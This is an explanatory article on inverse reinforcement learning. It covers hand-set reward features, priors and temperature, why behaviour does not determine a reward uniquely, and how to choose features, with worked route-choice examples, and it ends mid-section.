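# Hand-set features, priors and temperatures in inverse reinforcement learning

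## What inverse reinforcement learning does and what its user must supply

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour, such as a driver's logged trips or a pilot's control movements. The output is a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number according to how good it is for that agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, a programmer writes the reward function, and the algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

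Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published an early algorithm for it in 2000. The main attraction was that good reward functions are hard to write. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) contrasts chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with jobs like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where it is unclear what formula a programmer should write. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses the example of a car merging into congested traffic. A designer could give the car +1 whenever an action brings its speed closer to that of the traffic near the junction, and −1 whenever an action does the opposite. This reward does not account for the gaps to the cars in front and behind, so the designer adds terms, watches what happens, and adjusts. Recordings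 of people merging already reflect these considerations, and IRL is meant to extract them so that demonstrations replace the hand-written reward.

It is less clear how much writing by hand inverse reinforcement learning removes. In the best-known early application, which Arora and Doshi also describe, researchers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences from flight recordings and then trained a helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres. The learned reward was a function of 24 features of the flight. Somebody had to supply those features, and the researchers used the recordings to learn how much each one counted.

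### The decision problem behind the behaviour

Most IRL methods describe the observed agent with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The reward function R assigns a number to each state and action. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones.

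A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and it may be random. Its value from a starting state is the discounted reward that it collects on average:

V^π(s₀) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

An optimal policy has the highest achievable value from every state. Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

In IRL, the observed agent is called the expert, even if it performs poorly, and the algorithm is called the learner. A demonstration is a sequence of states the expert visited and actions it took. The learner receives a set of demonstrations and the whole MDP except the reward function R, and must find the R that best explains the expert's behavior.

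IRL methods differ mainly in how they define "best explains". *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a common definition, which is to find a reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere meets this definition because it makes every policy optimal, so something more is needed to choose a reward.

Inferring a reward, rather than copying actions, can help a learner act in situations the expert never demonstrated. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly and has an expert's routes to learn from. By copying, the robot can learn to turn right at a particular intersection, but it has nothing to go on at an intersection the expert never visited. If it instead infers a preference for higher speed limits and fewer stop signs,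 it can plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration.

### A driver with two routes

According to Rawat and Rust, the largest published application of IRL they know of estimates travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. A much smaller route-choice example, with one driver and two routes, is enough to show the parts of an IRL problem.

The driver goes from home to work every day. Route A is 10 km long and involves no waiting. Route B is 8 km long, with 2 minutes of waiting at crossings. Over ten days the driver takes A eight times and B twice. Suppose the person setting up the learner believes that only distance and waiting matter, and writes the reward of a trip as

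R = −(w_km × km + w_wait × minutes)

The two unknown weights measure how much the driver dislikes each kilometre travelled and each minute of waiting. The MDP has one state (at home, about to leave) and two possible actions. The episode ends after the driver takes one, so the discount factor has no effect.

### Linear rewards and feature expectations

The route reward is an instance of the form that most IRL methods use. The user lists k measurable properties of a state or action, called reward features, and the reward is their weighted sum:

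R(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_kφ_k(s, a)

Here φ is the list of feature values and w is the list of weights. For the driver, φ holds kilometres and minutes, both with a minus sign. The learner only has to find the k weights, instead of searching through all possible functions.

The linear form has a second benefit. Put w·φ in place of R in the formula for value, and the weights come out in front of the sum:

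V^π = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The vector μ(π) is the policy's feature expectation, the average discounted total of each feature under the policy. Under a linear reward, the policy's value depends only on this vector and the weights. The learner can estimate the expert's feature expectation without knowing the weights, by averaging the discounted feature totals over the demonstrations. The driver's ten trips average 9.6 km and 0.4 minutes of waiting.

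Gammelli and colleagues derive a guarantee from this. Two policies with feature expectations μ₁ and μ₂ differ in value by w·(μ₁ − μ₂). If the weight vector w has length at most 1, this difference can't be larger than the distance between μ₁ and μ₂. So a learner whose policy nearly reproduces the expert's feature expectation does nearly as well as the expert on the true reward, even if it never finds the true weights. Pieter Abbeel and Ng built their 2004 apprenticeship learning method on this guarantee.

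The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. If the driver also takes A because B passes a school, and no feature records schools, a policy can match the kilometres and minutes perfectly and still do badly by the driver's standards. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robotics paper, likewise calls the choice of features critical to which rewards a robot can learn.

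### An expert who is not consistent

The driver takes A on eight days and B on two. An agent that strictly preferred A and always acted on it would never take B, so a learner that insists on perfect optimality has trouble with this record. Rawat and Rust note that the optimal policy of an MDP generally picks a single action in each state. Economists who fit such models explain the variation by assuming that the person sees things the analyst does not: perhaps the radio reported roadworks on two of the mornings. Much of the IRL literature treats the variation as noise in the choice itself. Either way, a standard formula for the choice probabilities is

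P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q\*(s, a; R)) / Σ_b exp(β Q\*(s, b; R))

where the sum runs over all actions b available in the state. An agent that follows this formula is Boltzmann-rational. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action takes nearly all the probability. In between, costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, which is most of the formula's appeal. (Some papers, the survey by Arora and Doshi among them, divide by β instead of multiplying, and their β is then the temperature, the inverse of the one above.)

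For the two routes, Q\* is just the reward of the trip, and the probability of taking A is

P(A) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B)))

If the days are independent, the probability of the whole record, called the likelihood of the demonstrations, is P(A)⁸(1 − P(A))². It depends on w_km, w_wait and β, and the learner can use it to score any candidate reward against the data.

### The loop

Arora and Doshi give a template that many IRL methods fit. Stripped down, it has four steps:

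1. Guess a reward, for instance by picking starting weights.
2. Solve the MDP with that reward, which gives the behaviour the guess predicts.
3. Compare the predicted behaviour with the demonstrations.
4. Update the reward to shrink the mismatch, then go back and solve again, until the mismatch is small enough.

In the driver example, solving means adding up the cost of each route and putting the results into the formula for P(A). If the prediction is below eight days in ten, the learner can raise w_wait, which makes B look worse, or lower w_km, which makes A's extra distance matter less. Either change can correct the prediction, so the eight-in-ten figure alone doesn't determine the weights. On a real road network, solving is a full planning problem that the learner has to repeat on every pass, and this takes most of the computing time.

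The methods differ mostly in how they make the comparison. Apprenticeship learning compares feature expectations and adjusts the weights to close the gap. Maximum entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, also requires the feature expectations to match. Many distributions over trajectories satisfy that requirement, so the method chooses the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond the match. That distribution has the Boltzmann form, with a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

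Bayesian IRL, from Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir in 2007, keeps a whole distribution over rewards instead of a single guess. It starts from a prior, which says how plausible each reward function is before any demonstrations come in, and multiplies it by the likelihood:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) × P(R)

The result is the posterior, which usually can't be computed exactly. The algorithm instead takes a random walk through candidate rewards, solves the MDP for the candidates it visits, and visits rewards more often when their prior times likelihood is high.

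### What goes in by hand

Each step of the loop uses something that the demonstrations do not provide. The table lists these hand-set inputs and where each one first has an effect.

| Hand-set input | What the user decides | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| States, actions, transition model | How finely to describe the world, and what each action leads to | Before the loop, then at every solving step |
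| Discount factor γ | How much later rewards count | Solving, and the feature totals in the comparison |
| Reward features and their scaling | Which properties can matter to the expert, and in what units | The first guess |
| Form of the reward | A weighted sum, a decision tree, a neural network of some design | The first guess |
| Prior or penalty | Which rewards to favour when several fit | The update |
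| Rationality coefficient β | How noisy the expert is | The comparison, where values become choice probabilities |
| Measure of mismatch and stopping threshold | What counts as a difference, and how small is small enough | The comparison and the end of the loop |

No single method needs every input in the table. Apprenticeship learning has no β but needs a limit on the length of the weight vector. Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm has no prior, but it favors small reward values, which has a similar effect. Some methods estimate the transition model from data. A neural network can take raw observations instead of a feature list, but the user must then design the network.

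The inputs also interact. If the user records waiting in seconds instead of minutes, the right w_wait shrinks by a factor of 60. By itself this is only a change of units, but if a prior or penalty favours small weights, it changes which reward the learner picks.

### A survey's complaint, and what became of it

Arora and Doshi list manual inputs among the field's shortcomings. They write that IRL aims to reduce the hand-tuning of rewards, but that all the methods have some parameters that could get hard to tune in state spaces larger than a few dozen states. For example, the base features of the reward, the prior in Bayesian methods and the control parameter β "continue to require manual input".

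The passage contains two claims. The survey's own account of the methods supports the first, that people still set these inputs by hand. The second, that setting them gets harder beyond a few dozen states, has no experiment or citation behind it, so it is best read as the judgement of two people who had read a great many papers. Shortly after, there is a separate complaint that the methods themselves do not scale reasonably past a few dozen states or ten actions. It uses the same figure, but it is about what the algorithms can handle, not how hard they are to tune.

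The journal version, *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021), omits the preprint's passage on manual input. Its concluding section keeps the complaint about scaling almost word for word, which fits a little awkwardly with an earlier section that credits maximum entropy IRL with results on thousands of states, with the help of approximations. Manual inputs were still a problem in 2021. The journal version still calls most of the foundational methods highly sensitive to the selection of features, and Arora and Doshi know of no method that explicitly sets out to reduce that dependence. They still say that hand-designed features add to the engineering burden. They also describe several priors from which a user of Bayesian IRL can choose, and they describe β as something to tune when the demonstrations are likely to be noisy. But the journal version no longer links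 tuning to the number of states, so anyone who wants to cite that link has only the 2018 preprint.

More recent work suggests that the first claim still holds. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) teach a simulated robot arm to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. They use a linear reward, a prior over its weights, and a Boltzmann-rational model of the demonstrator. They write that the features may be hand-crafted, learned, or extracted from a language model, but the method assumes that a list of candidate features already exists. For the coffee task, the relevant features are the distance to the laptop, the height above the table, the distance to the person, and how upright the cup is.

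## Why behaviour alone does not determine the reward

Collecting more demonstrations is only a limited substitute for setting features, priors and temperatures by hand. Even a complete, error-free record of what the expert does in every state is compatible with many reward functions, and the one the learner returns depends on something the user has supplied. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Identifiability depends on what the user is willing to assume, and some of these assumptions are easier to give up than others.

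### The reward that always fits

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, started with the easiest case, in which the learner knows the expert's whole policy and the policy is optimal. Let the reward depend only on the state, and call the expert's action a₁ in every state (relabelling the actions makes this possible for any deterministic policy). Write P_a for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a. The value of the policy satisfies V = R + γP_{a₁}V, so V = (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to better next states on average. For every other action a, this means

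(P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

These inequalities are linear in R. Every constant reward satisfies them, including the all-zero reward, and multiplying any solution by a positive number gives another solution.

To pick one solution, Ng and Russell added two preferences: deviating from the expert's policy should be costly, and the rewards should be small. Their linear program maximises

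Σ_s min_{a≠a₁} [(P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R](s) − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

subject to the inequalities above and a cap, |R(s)| ≤ R_max. The first sum is the margin. In each state it measures how much worse the best alternative action is than the expert's (up to a factor of γ). The second is the size penalty. The user sets λ and R_max. Both sums grow in proportion to R, so the cap decides the scale of the answer, and if λ is too large the best solution is R = 0 again.

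Neither preference comes from the expert. The expert may have been close to indifferent between two actions, but the margin term still favours a reward that makes one look clearly better than the other.

Degenerate solutions remain a problem in current work. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) rule out the zero reward by requiring all rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one. A constant reward across all states and actions still meets their constraints, and they warn that a solver may return it, depending on the objective or the tie-breaking rule.

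### What ten days of driving determine

Noise in the expert's choices helps a little. A perfectly optimal driver reveals only which route is better, whereas the choice frequencies of a Boltzmann-rational driver also depend on how much better it is. In the route example, the ratio of the choice probabilities is exp(β(R(A) − R(B))), and the best-fitting ratio is 8/2 = 4. With 10 km for A, and 8 km and 2 minutes of waiting for B,

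R(A) − R(B) = −10w_km + 8w_km + 2w_wait = 2(w_wait − w_km)

so the data determine

β(w_wait − w_km) = ln 4 / 2 = 0.693

and nothing else. Ten thousand days with the same proportions would make the 0.693 more certain, but would still leave one equation for three unknowns. The table sets β = 1 and compares three pairs of weights that satisfy it. The last column gives their predictions if roadworks lengthen route A to 12 km.

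| w_km | w_wait | What the weights mean | Route A today | Route A at 12 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.793 | A minute of waiting is as bad as 7.9 km | 80% | 77% |
| 2 | 2.693 | A minute of waiting is as bad as 1.35 km | 80% | 7% |
| −0.693 | 0 | The driver enjoys distance and doesn't mind waiting | 80% | 94% |

The likelihood of the ten days is the same in every row. Most people would still reject the last row at once because of what they know about drivers.

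The remaining unknown, β, is less troublesome. Doubling both weights and halving β changes no prediction for any pair of routes. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, therefore set the temperature to 1 and read rewards in those units, since behaviour doesn't separately identify the two scales. (A wrong β can still do harm once a prior restricts the size of the weights.)

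### Shaping

A further ambiguity arises when the expert makes several decisions in a row. Suppose the driver can take the main road straight to work, with a reward of −3, or take a side road to a bridge, with a reward of −1, and then cross the bridge to work, with a reward of −3. With γ = 0.9, the bridge route is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −3.7. The main road is better by 0.7, so at β = 1 the driver takes the side road on 33% of days.

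Now pick any function h that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward of each step from s to s′ to

R′ = R + γh(s′) − h(s)

Let h be −10 at the bridge and 0 at home and at work. The side road now has a reward of −1 − 9 = −10, and crossing the bridge has a reward of −3 + 10 = 7. The driver now seems to hate the side road and love the bridge, but the whole trip is still worth −10 + 0.9 × 7 = −3.7, and the driver behaves as before.

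Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that adding γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′ never changes the best action. This technique is known as potential-based shaping. Along any path, the added terms are γh(s₁) − h(s₀), then γ²h(s₂) − γh(s₁), and so on. Each term cancels part of the next, leaving only −h(s₀) (plus a final term that vanishes with discounting or with h = 0 at the end). Every course of action from the same starting state gains or loses the same amount, so neither the best action nor the Boltzmann probabilities change.

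The converse also holds for a Boltzmann-type agent with known transitions, discount factor and temperature. Van der Laan and colleagues note that every reward that produces the same behaviour differs from the true one by such a function h. Behaviour in a single environment can therefore narrow the reward down to this set, but no further.

The choice between these rewards matters when the environment changes. Suppose the city extends the side road so that it leads directly to work. Under the original reward, the side road (−1) is now better than the main road (−3), and the driver takes it on 88% of days. A learner that had settled on the shaped reward would compare −10 with −3 and predict that the driver takes the side road less than once in a thousand days. Rawat and Rust warn more generally that rewards that cannot be distinguished by any amount of behaviour in one environment may imply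 different behaviour under different transition probabilities.

### What a second environment adds

The same example shows a way out. Before the extension, the log-odds of the side road are

r(side) + 0.9 r(bridge) − r(main) = −0.7

and afterwards they are r(side) − r(main) = 2. Subtracting one from the other gives 0.9 r(bridge) = −2.7, so r(bridge) = −3, the true value. Only a constant added to both roads out of home remains open, and no choice in either version of the city depends on it.

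Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved a general result of this kind in 2021. As Rawat and Rust summarise it, the learner can identify the reward up to a constant if it observes the agent in two environments with sufficiently different transition laws. The result assumes that the temperature is known.

A second discount factor can also determine the reward. A less patient driver with the same reward but γ = 0.5 has log-odds of 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = 0.5 for the side road in the original city. Comparing this with −0.7 again gives r(bridge) = −3, provided the learner knows both discount factors. Rawat and Rust also cite 2024 work by Jiayu Yao and colleagues in which experts with different planning horizons reveal both the rewards and the discount factors.

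The discount factors need to be sufficiently different because small errors affect the estimate more when they are close. An error of 0.1 in the difference between the two log-odds shifts the estimate of r(bridge) by 0.25 when the second driver's discount factor is 0.5, but by 2 when it is 0.85. The method also relies on the reward staying the same and on the expert understanding the new situation. A driver who hasn't heard about the extension would keep to the main road, and the learner would wrongly infer that the driver dislikes the side road.

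### Normalisation in economics

Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. They fit softmax models of sequential decisions to data about people and firms, and they usually state which assumption makes the reward unique.

To recover rewards from behaviour, an analyst has to assume one number per state. The probabilities of the |A| actions in a state sum to one, so they provide only |A| − 1 independent numbers for |A| unknown rewards. Analysts commonly choose an anchor action in each state and assume its reward is known. If the transitions and discount factor are also known, the choice probabilities then determine all the other rewards. For example, John Rust's model of when to replace a bus engine sets the reward of one action to zero (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, 2025).

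Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the use of an anchor action. The analyst chooses a reference policy and specifies its average reward in each state, and exactly one reward function then fits both the behaviour and those averages. An anchor action is the special case in which the reference policy always takes that action. With β = 1, anchoring route A at zero gives the two routes rewards of 0 and −1.386, while requiring the rewards to average zero gives 0.693 and −0.693. The difference is 1.386 in both cases, so the predictions are the same.

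With more than one decision, a wrong normalisation can lead to wrong predictions. In the bridge example, suppose the analyst correctly sets the main road at −3 but also sets crossing the bridge to zero, because it is the only action available there and zero seems neutral. The data then imply −3.7 for the side road. The model fits the original city perfectly, but it predicts that the driver will take the extended side road on 33% of days, when the right figure is 88%. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason. They also point out that using the logarithm of the observed choice probability, log π(a|s), as the reward always gives a perfect fit. For the ten days of driving, this reward is ln 0.8 = −0.223 for A and ln 0.2 = −1.609 for B, which only restates the record of trips. A good fit in the environment that produced the data is therefore no evidence that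 the learner has found the reward.

Some questions can be answered without a normalisation. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that log π gives the right difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. It also correctly predicts what the agent will do after losing some of its options, for instance when a platform removes an item from a menu. An analyst therefore doesn't need the true reward to compare policies in the observed environment, but does need it to carry the reward to a new one.

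These results also assume that the analyst knows what the expert believes. Analysts usually assume rational expectations, meaning that the expert's beliefs about what each action leads to match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which Axel Anderson and colleagues (2025) instead took the reward as known (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing it) and inferred the servers' beliefs about their own serves. Anderson and colleagues attribute the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. If they had assumed accurate beliefs, they would have had to explain the same serves some other way, perhaps by a preference for serving in one direction.

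### When the expert's way of planning is unknown too

Each result above relies on a formula that links reward to behaviour, and people systematically depart from these formulas. An apparent remedy is to drop the formula and learn both the reward and how people plan from the same data.

Kim and colleagues replace the formula with a weaker assumption, a bound on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best achievable. They keep every reward that satisfies all the bounds. In their units, a bound of 1 excludes no rewards. A bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward, and their recovery guarantees assume that this hasn't happened. The user must still set the bounds, but no longer has to specify in what way the demonstrators go wrong.

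Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that assumes nothing about the link between reward and behaviour. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner knows the person's policy perfectly and looks for pairs with p(R) equal to that policy. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy.

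Acting on a guess about the reward is therefore risky. For any reward R, a policy's losses under R and −R add up to the gap between the best and worst achievable values of R, so at least one of the losses is half the gap or more. Whatever the learner does, its regret is therefore at least half the maximum under some reward it can't rule out. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

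When many hypotheses fit the data, the standard remedy is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that fits also yields the policy, by applying p to R, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three useless pairs come close to this minimum:

- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero;
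- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

A preference for simplicity does not determine the sign of the reward either. Reversing both the reward and the planner that a sensible observer would choose gives a person who wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what they want. The reversed pair produces the same behaviour, and its program is about as long. In the route example, the reversal makes β negative. With β = −1, the ten days of driving imply w_wait − w_km = −0.693, so the driver minds distance more than waiting and tends to pick the route they like less. Observing the driver in a second city doesn't help, because the reversed pair makes the same predictions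 as the original there too.

### How far the argument reaches

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the three useless pairs are close to the simplest, and that the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. They argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is much more complex than the useless ones, because a full account of human bias would need so much detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine, and the right planner would have to reproduce this.

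The theorems allow competing hypotheses to differ in length by a few bits, and a standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit. A ten-bit difference therefore gives odds of roughly a thousand to one. If the ordinary planner happened to be ten bits shorter than the reversed one in some programming language, the prior would favour the reward with the right sign. But this would justify the inference only if there were a reason to choose that language, and that reason would itself be an assumption about how people plan.

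The argument applies to a learner that relies only on behaviour and a simplicity prior. Common IRL methods fix the form of the planner in advance, and a positive β excludes the reversed pair. Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few minimal assumptions about planner and reward will let the learner infer the rest from enough data. People often agree in their judgements of each other's wants and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

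The practical response is to make modest assumptions and test them where they could fail. Rawat and Rust point to Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006), who studied a school subsidy experiment in Mexico. They estimated a model of families' decisions on the control group, and it accurately predicted how the subsidy changed the treatment group's behaviour. Peter Lee and colleagues (2026) had a similar success with consumers of serialised content. Predicting the effect of a change is a harder test than predicting held-out demonstrations from the same environment, which the reward log π would pass. The harder test can expose a poor choice of features, discount factor or noise model.

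People's responses to a subsidy can't reveal that an inferred reward has the wrong sign, because the opposite reward, paired with a planner that acts against it, predicts the same responses. The assumption that people mostly act for what they want rather than against it has to come from something other than their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch one possible source, the decision process itself. A poker player who calls with a strong hand may want the money and be judging by the odds, or she may want her opponent to win and be judging from his confidence that he has the better cards. Her action is the same in both cases, but the steps that led to it differ. Interpreting those steps still requires an assumption about what the parts of the process represent, which is much harder to check in a brain than in a program with named variables.

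Hardly anyone would dispute that a driver choosing between two routes wants a good trip. The driver's systematic mistakes are harder to identify. If the driver takes route A out of habit but would be happier with B, a model that allows only random errors will infer a preference for A. Owain Evans and colleagues have inferred biases such as short-sighted planning together with preferences, but they had to specify which biases to look for. People also sometimes disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles. The participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Whoever sets up the learner then has to decide which choices to treat as errors.

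## Choosing reward features by hand

An IRL method can only express an expert's preferences through the features on its list. If the list leaves out something the expert cares about, the method attributes the effect to whatever is there. A workable procedure for writing the list has five steps:

1. List what the expert may care about. For a commuter this could be distance, waiting, tolls, traffic and the school on the corner.
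2. Make each item measurable. A road map has no entry for stress, but it does allow the learner to count left turns.
3. Remove duplicates, meaning features that always rise and fall together or always add up to the same total.
4. Set the units, so that a difference of 1 matters about equally in every feature.
5. Test for omissions. Fit the weights, look for implausible signs, and check the predictions on choices of a different kind. If something is wrong, go back to the first step.

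In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) call choosing features notoriously challenging even for expert designers, because nobody can list in advance everything that may matter in a real task.

### Lanes and distances

Researchers who build the world themselves can avoid this difficulty. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square blocks. Each block has one feature, equal to 1 when the agent is inside the block and 0 otherwise. They gave each block a reward of zero with probability 0.9 and a random positive reward otherwise, so about six blocks had a nonzero reward in a typical grid. The demonstrations had to determine 64 weights, rather than a separate reward for each of the 16,384 cells. With only a few demonstrations,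 the method came close to the expert's performance. But the features could not have been wrong, since Abbeel and Ng generated the true reward from them.

Their second experiment, a highway simulator, is closer to ordinary practice. They say that people trade off several things when driving, including following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. The simulator's features cover only two things. Five features record which lane the car is in, counting the off-road strip on each side as a lane, and ten record the distance to the closest car in the same lane, in whole car lengths, with zero meaning a collision. Speed is fixed, so it needs no feature. Lane changes have no feature either, so no choice of weights could penalise them directly.

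One of the two researchers then drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the method found weights for each. For a "nice" driver, who avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, the collision weight was −0.077 and the right lane's was 0.032. For a "nasty" driver, who hit as many cars as possible, the collision weight was +0.234. The nice driver was meant to prefer the middle lane to the left one, but the two lanes' weights were almost equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. Abbeel and Ng point out that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. They picked each policy by inspection after 30 iterations and judged that the learned policies reproduced all five styles, though they had no true reward to score them against.

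One of the five lane features is redundant, because the car is always in exactly one of the five lanes. Adding the same number to all five weights therefore changes the value of every policy equally and doesn't affect behaviour. In this method, the limit on the length of the weight vector determines which of these equivalent sets of weights is chosen.

### What a road map records

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied drivers whose real preferences they did not know. They collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and about 13,000 trips. They assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance, but their road data included no direct measure of these. It did include each road's type, speed and number of lanes, and they classified the turns from one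 road segment to the next. They divided these four characteristics into categories to get 22 features, such as miles of interstate or the number of hard left turns, but none for traffic.

Ziebart and colleagues then learned the cost of each category from the trips. They fixed interstate driving at 65 miles per hour, which let them express the costs in seconds. They also learned a cost of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, whatever its length, which counts against routes with many short streets.

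This list also has redundant features, because the miles by road type, by speed and by number of lanes each add up to the length of the trip. Adding one second per mile to every road-type cost and subtracting it from every speed cost leaves the total for every route unchanged, so the cost of a single category has little meaning by itself. Comparing two road types avoids this ambiguity, but fast roads are mostly large ones, and the data may not separate the effects of speed and size well.

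### Twenty-four features and an hour of tuning

The helicopter work was more complicated than Arora and Doshi's summary suggests. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues used 24 squared quantities as features: the helicopter's deviations from a target flight path, the control inputs, the changes in those inputs between consecutive time steps, and errors accumulated over time.

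The team added some of these features after bad flights. The first controllers switched rapidly between low and high inputs, so the team added a penalty for changing the inputs. This worked for funnels, a manoeuvre in which the helicopter flies a circle while steeply tilted, but flips and rolls need fast changes, so the team planned the inputs first and penalised only departures from the plan. They added accumulated orientation error because wind and modelling errors pushed the helicopter steadily off target. Without the heading part of this term, funnels had heading errors of 20 to 40 degrees, compared with typically 15 degrees in the final version. Adding accumulated position error, which seemed just as sensible, brought no benefit, and giving it a larger weight often made the controllers unstable.

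Abbeel and colleagues recorded a pilot flying a helicopter and ran Abbeel and Ng's method to find the reward weights. The method's intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly, so the team set the weights by hand. They compared the helicopter's flight with the pilot's and raised or lowered the weights of the features that differed most. For the flip, they spent about an hour finding weights that worked in their simulator. The real helicopter then oscillated, which it did not do under the pilot's control, so they increased the penalty for changing inputs.

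### Leaving out the waiting time

Unlike the oscillating helicopter, the route example gives no obvious sign that a feature is missing. Suppose the user lists distance but forgets waiting. The difference in reward between the routes reduces to −2w_km, and fitting the ten days at β = 1 gives −2w_km = ln 4, so w_km = −0.693. This is the weight of the distance-loving driver in the earlier table. That driver was one of many possible fits when waiting was included, but is the only fit without it.

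In the model, every extra kilometre doubles the odds of taking a route, because e^0.693 = 2. The model reproduces the driver's choices on the ten days exactly, but if a 15 km detour without waiting opens, it predicts that the driver will take the detour on 96% of days. This mistake, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias, arises because the longer route happens to be the one without waiting, so distance stands in for the missing waiting-time feature.

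The user could require w_km to be nonnegative. The best fit is then w_km = 0, which makes the two routes equally likely. This removes the absurd preference, but the user still doesn't know what caused it.

Adding a different kind of choice is more informative. Suppose the driver also makes ten trips to a gym, which is 4 km away by one road and 8 km by another, with no waiting on either, and takes the shorter road nine times. With both distance and waiting as features, w_km = 0.549 and w_wait = 1.242 fit the commute and the gym trips exactly. With distance alone, fitting the commute requires a negative weight and fitting the gym trips requires a positive one. The best compromise, w_km = 0.21, fits neither. It predicts route A on 40% of days instead of 80%, and the shorter road to the gym on 70% of trips instead of 90%.

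### Why not list everything

A very long list of features makes omissions less likely. In the extreme case, which Abbeel and Ng mention, every combination of state and action has its own feature, and the weighted sum can represent any reward. But each weight then applies to only one situation, so the learner loses much of its ability to generalise.

Long lists also need more data. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their method comes within ε of the expert's performance if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

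m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

where k is the number of features. The learner has to estimate k averages from the demonstrations, and small errors in each of them add up. For 95% confidence and a loss of at most a tenth of the largest possible value, the formula asks for about 19,000 demonstrations with 15 features and about 100,000 with 64. These are worst-case figures, and the grid experiment needed nothing like that many. Even there, though, the method learned from fewer demonstrations when Abbeel and Ng gave it only the features with non-zero rewards.

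How fast the requirement grows with the number of features depends on the method. Ziebart and colleagues state that the error bounds for maximum entropy IRL grow only with the logarithm of the number of features, while margin-based methods rely on techniques that scale linearly. This comparison favors maximum entropy IRL a little, because its bound is on the error in the feature expectations, while Abbeel and Ng's is on the final loss in reward. Still, a method with logarithmic growth can use a longer list of features.

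More data of the same kind does not help with features that overlap. Suppose the user adds driving time to the route example, and every road in the record has traffic moving at 30 km/h. Each kilometre then takes two minutes, and the data determine only

w_km + 2w_min = 0.549

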